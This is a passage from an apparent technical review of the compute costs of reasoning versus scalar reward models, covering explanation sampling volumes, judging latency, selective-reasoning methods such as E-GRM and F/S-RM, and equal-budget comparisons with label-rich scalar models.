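LatentRM's training set contains 43,201 prompts, and Lee and colleagues sample eight explanations for each, or 345,608 in one pass through the data. Each explanation can be up to 8,192 tokens long, so one pass generates at most about 2.8 billion tokens. The true number is probably much lower. Lee and colleagues don't report an average length, but the reasoning that Liu, Yu and colleagues collected from their reference judge averaged 982 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per explanation, LatentRM would generate about 346 million tokens, an eighth of the maximum. Its explanations may be longer than that, because each one covers up to eight answers.

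Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, and LatentRM trains both its writer and its scorer on every explanation. Training on the explanations therefore takes about six times as much arithmetic as sampling them. Sampling can still take longer, because the writer generates tokens one at a time, while training can process all the tokens of a finished explanation at once.

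Critique-out-Loud samples far fewer explanations than LatentRM. LatentRM's dataset has two to eight answers per prompt, or between 117,000 and 207,000 answers in total. On this dataset, Critique-out-Loud would generate one explanation per answer and could reuse it in later passes. LatentRM assesses every answer eight times and would need new explanations for a second pass. But Critique-out-Loud also needs its teacher, a 405B model, to explain every answer, and each of the teacher's tokens takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as one from an 8B model.

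Other methods with online generation vary widely in how much they sample:

| Reward model | Sampling during online training | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 7 for each of about 63,000 pairs | About 440,000 per pass |
| LatentRM | 8 for each of 43,201 prompts | 345,608 |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM | 8 for each of 64 pairs, over 400 steps | 204,800 |
| 4B reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues | 8 for each of 16 prompts, over 300 steps | 38,400 |

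The last judge gained more than 20 points of accuracy with a ninth as many explanations as LatentRM, so online generation doesn't always need hundreds of thousands of samples. The counts include groups whose verdicts are all right or all wrong, which take as much compute to sample as the others.

### Judging an answer

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of scoring time. Their Fast-Slow Thinking RM (F/S-RM) uses the same weights either to output its verdict as a single letter or to generate reasoning first. The 4B version takes 0.047 seconds for a letter and 21.5 seconds with reasoning, about 460 times as long. The 8B version takes 0.117 and 27.0 seconds, a difference of about 230 times.

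Reasoning increases computation by much less than these ratios. After reading the input, the 8B model takes about 0.036 seconds to produce each additional token. At that speed, its average reasoning times correspond to roughly 600 tokens on RewardBench, 700 on RM-Bench and 900 on JudgeBench. The inputs, which the model has to process with or without reasoning, average 599, 1,006 and 1,660 tokens respectively. By this estimate, reasoning multiplies the total number of tokens processed by only 1.5 to 2. Jayarao and colleagues measured a similar increase for their 4B judge, which did 1.8 times as much arithmetic when reasoning.

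Most of the extra time comes from producing tokens in sequence. For each new token, the processor has to load all of the model's weights from memory, and when it writes only one explanation at a time, it spends most of its time loading them. A server that writes many explanations at once can use each load for all of them. The processor time per judgement then falls towards the smaller ratio, although each explanation in progress also takes up memory.

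### Waiting for the judge

In the scaling study by Raychev and colleagues, each step of policy training used 192 prompts, with one pair of stories per prompt. The judge compared each pair in both orders, giving 384 judgements per step and about 177,000 over the 460 steps of the main experiments. A reasoning judge therefore generates one explanation for every story the policy generates, and over the whole run it generates more than four times as many explanations as the 4B judge sampled in its first 300 steps of training.

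If an 8B judge took as long as F/S-RM and handled one pair at a time, the 384 judgements would take 2.9 hours with reasoning and 45 seconds without. Running them in parallel would be much faster, but the policy still couldn't be updated until the longest explanation was finished. At 0.036 seconds per token, a single explanation of 8,192 tokens would take almost five minutes. Raychev and colleagues don't report explanation lengths, training hours or total arithmetic. They found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 explanations made the judges modestly more accurate, but they used only one per ordering to limit computation, since five would have meant 1,920 explanations per step.

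How a judge compares answers also affects how much computation is needed. LatentRM can assess all the answers to a prompt in one explanation. Lee and colleagues' policy training uses 128 prompts per step with four answers each, so it needs only 128 explanations per step, while comparing every pair of answers would take 768. Wang and colleagues' ranking-based reward, RRC, relies on many such comparisons. The policy improved further when they spent more computation on the reward model or added more fixed answers to compare with, so the most useful reward may also require the most computation.

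*SHE* (2025) trains models to judge whether products match a shopper's search. Adding a reward model that grades each step of the policy's reasoning raised the total training cost to about 1.5 times that of standard methods. This is a rough figure for the total overhead, which includes more than the explanations, and the ratio would be different for a policy that writes long stories. In a separate comparison on 13,000 samples from the live service, a generative reward model raised the policy's F1 score from 77.04 to 77.66, and a scalar one raised it to 77.31.

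### Reasoning when quick answers disagree

A reward model can save computation by reasoning only about difficult inputs. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents E-GRM, which identifies these inputs by sampling. The model first gives five quick answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns the majority answer. Otherwise it writes eight chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

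On the MATH problems, 58 percent needed no long reasoning. Xue and colleagues state that this cut the average time by 62 percent and the arithmetic by 49 percent, but their own results table shows smaller savings:

| Version, based on a 14B model | Accuracy | Arithmetic (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 |
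| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither component | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 |

The full method uses 34 percent less arithmetic and 39 percent less time than always reasoning (the last row). The 49 percent figure is the increase in arithmetic from always reasoning, equivalent to a 33 percent saving for the full method. The full method is also more accurate, so some long chains of thought must have led the model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

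The count of 23.4 trillion operations probably doesn't include every sample. A 14B model needs about 28 billion operations per token, so the count covers about 840 tokens. That is plausible for one problem and its solution, but it would leave only about 100 tokens for each of eight chains of thought. Xue and colleagues also say that the five quick answers add less than 5 percent to the time of a single generation, but the answers run in parallel, so they can still use considerable computation. It is also unclear which procedure Xue and colleagues measured, because their appendix describes a version that starts from one answer instead of five.

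The savings may not carry over to preferences. Five guesses at a mathematics problem will rarely agree, but if a model guesses at random between two answers, at least four of its five verdicts will agree 37.5 percent of the time. Five samples could also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Xue and colleagues report the savings only for problem solving, although they also tested their models on preference benchmarks. The 32B version scored 91.5 percent on RewardBench and 79.2 percent on RM-Bench, about the same as RM-R1 at that size.

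### Reasoning when the first verdict is uncertain

F/S-RM needs only one quick verdict. Wu and colleagues first train the model to assign high probability to the correct letter, "A" or "B", and little to any other token. They then use GRPO to train it to reason when the word "tie" is added to the end of the input. The quick verdict comes from the model's ordinary output layer, so F/S-RM doesn't produce a scalar score for each answer.

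F/S-RM reasons only if two measures are both below their thresholds. The first is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". The second is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely other tokens, which falls when the model gives more probability to irrelevant words. Each threshold is the measure's average over training pairs that the quick mode judged correctly. For the 8B model, the threshold for the gap is 0.642. If "A" has a probability of 0.90 and "B" 0.09, the gap is 0.81 and the model answers without reasoning. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.24, the gap is 0.51, so whether the model reasons depends on the second measure.

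The table shows accuracy for the 8B model in percent, along with the savings compared with reasoning about every pair:

| Test set | Quick verdict | Always reasons | Selective | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |

The selective model saved about a quarter of the time on average without losing accuracy. The times cover the whole process, including the quick verdict that every pair receives. That verdict adds almost no time when the model goes on to reason, because the model reuses what it computed from the input. However, Wu and colleagues list eight sampling repetitions for their evaluation without saying whether the accuracies are averages over eight runs or votes among eight explanations. If they are votes, a single judgement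 would take about eight times as long as the reported times suggest.

The models saved the smallest share of tokens on tasks where answers needed the most checking. On RM-Bench, the 8B model saved 54 percent of tokens on safety pairs but 14 percent on mathematics. The 4B model saved 81 percent on safety and less than 1 percent on code. This fits the pattern that the router in *Reasoning Is Not Free* relies on.

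Wu and colleagues report that the thresholds triggered reasoning for 95.8 percent of the mistakes it could fix. Choosing pairs at random would have caught about 61 percent, because the model reasoned about that share of all pairs. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 25.7 percent of cases but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 18.1 percent. A perfect rule for choosing between the quick and reasoned verdicts would have reached 90.3 percent accuracy, 17 points more than the selective model.

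The thresholds also appear to be cautious. When the 8B model used only the gap between the two letters, it saved 41 percent of tokens on average, nearly twice as many, and was only 0.14 points less accurate than when it reasoned every time. Confidence can't identify every mistake, though. The quick mode was wrong on 214 of the 5,687 pairs where the model stopped early, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of those mistakes.

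### Spending the same computation elsewhere

Selective reasoning makes explanations cheaper, but the money might be better spent on a larger scalar model, several scalar models or more labels. A fair test would give each option the same budget. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on mathematics, where a verifier helps choose among many sampled solutions. Verifiers that only output a score could do worse on their own than those that write out their reasoning. But combining the scores with a vote for the most common answer beat written verification at a fixed budget, by up to 15.3 percent on the AIME 2025 competition problems. Similarly, E-GRM's small scoring model added 5.6 points over a majority vote at almost no cost.

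The result doesn't settle the question for preferences, because 50 stories written for the same prompt have no most common answer to vote for. Nobody seems to have published an equal-compute test for reward models that predict human preferences.

Raychev and colleagues' experiments come closest for larger models, although they stress that they didn't match computation. The table shows the peak ratings of 4B policies trained by judges of different sizes, all on one scale:

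| Size of the judge | Immediate verdict | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | About 1,353 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,451 |

An 8B judge that answers immediately uses twice as much arithmetic as a 4B judge that does the same, and about as much as a 4B judge would need to write an explanation, if F/S-RM's estimated lengths are typical. The 8B judge's policy peaked almost 200 points higher. The 14B judge without explanations beat the 8B judge with them by 212 points, again with roughly similar arithmetic and much less waiting. In these experiments, a larger judge was therefore a better use of computation than an explanation. But these are single runs, rated by a judge that also answers without reasoning.

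*Think Twice* (2025) argues the opposite, that making scalar models larger without adding reasoning brings diminishing returns, because small scalar models do almost as well as large ones. Its 14B model, which reasons in two rounds, averages 84.2 percent over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while the 70B scalar model INF-ORM averages 78.8. But these models differ in training data as well as size, so a shortage of good labels could explain why the scalar models plateau.

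Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), a family of scalar reward models, supports that explanation. Its developers combined human and machine work to collect a very large set of preference labels, 20 million by Wu and colleagues' count, whereas F/S-RM used 20,000 pairs. Both start from Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reward model | Labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
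|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B | 20 million | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| F/S-RM 4B, quick verdict | 20,000 | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| F/S-RM 4B, always reasons | 20,000 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 20 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| F/S-RM 8B, quick verdict | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| F/S-RM 8B, always reasons | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

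At 4B parameters, a scalar model trained on a thousand times as many labels matched the average accuracy of the model that writes out its reasoning. At 8B, the reasoning model was one point ahead. A 4B scalar model with enough labels also beats INF-ORM's 70.9 percent on RM-Bench by more than ten points, so INF-ORM's size doesn't explain its lower score. The reasoning models still lead on RM-Bench, by 3.0 points at 4B and 5.6 at 8B, while the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 models lead on RewardBench. None of the three test sets consists of human votes, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of labels from that of their quality or other differences in training.

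Developers pay for labels once, and each later judgement takes little compute. Explanations save on labels but take extra compute for every judgement, and one policy in the scaling study needed about 177,000 judgements. The more a reward model is used, the better an investment labels should be. Explanations suit a model that makes few judgements or a subject where labels are scarce.

There is even less evidence about ensembles. Two scalar models would use about as much arithmetic as one model of the same size that writes an explanation of typical length. Averaging 16 explanations barely helped Critique-out-Loud, probably because the explanations all came from one model and shared its errors. Averaging the scores of separately trained models might cancel out more errors.

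*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows how researchers could run a matched test. It compares ways of rewarding intermediate steps during reinforcement learning. An earlier comparison gave each method the same number of training iterations, which hid the extra text that some methods generate. The matched version counts every generated token, including those in groups that training discards, and its budgets range from 8.25 to 22.25 million tokens. Even the largest budget is less than a tenth of what LatentRM would generate at 1,000 tokens per explanation, so a small version of such a test would be feasible. For reward models, the budget would also have to include text from teachers, the cost of labels and all the explanations written while training a policy. Each option would also need its own tuning, because the original learning rate made every method in the study deteriorate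 or collapse over the longer matched runs.
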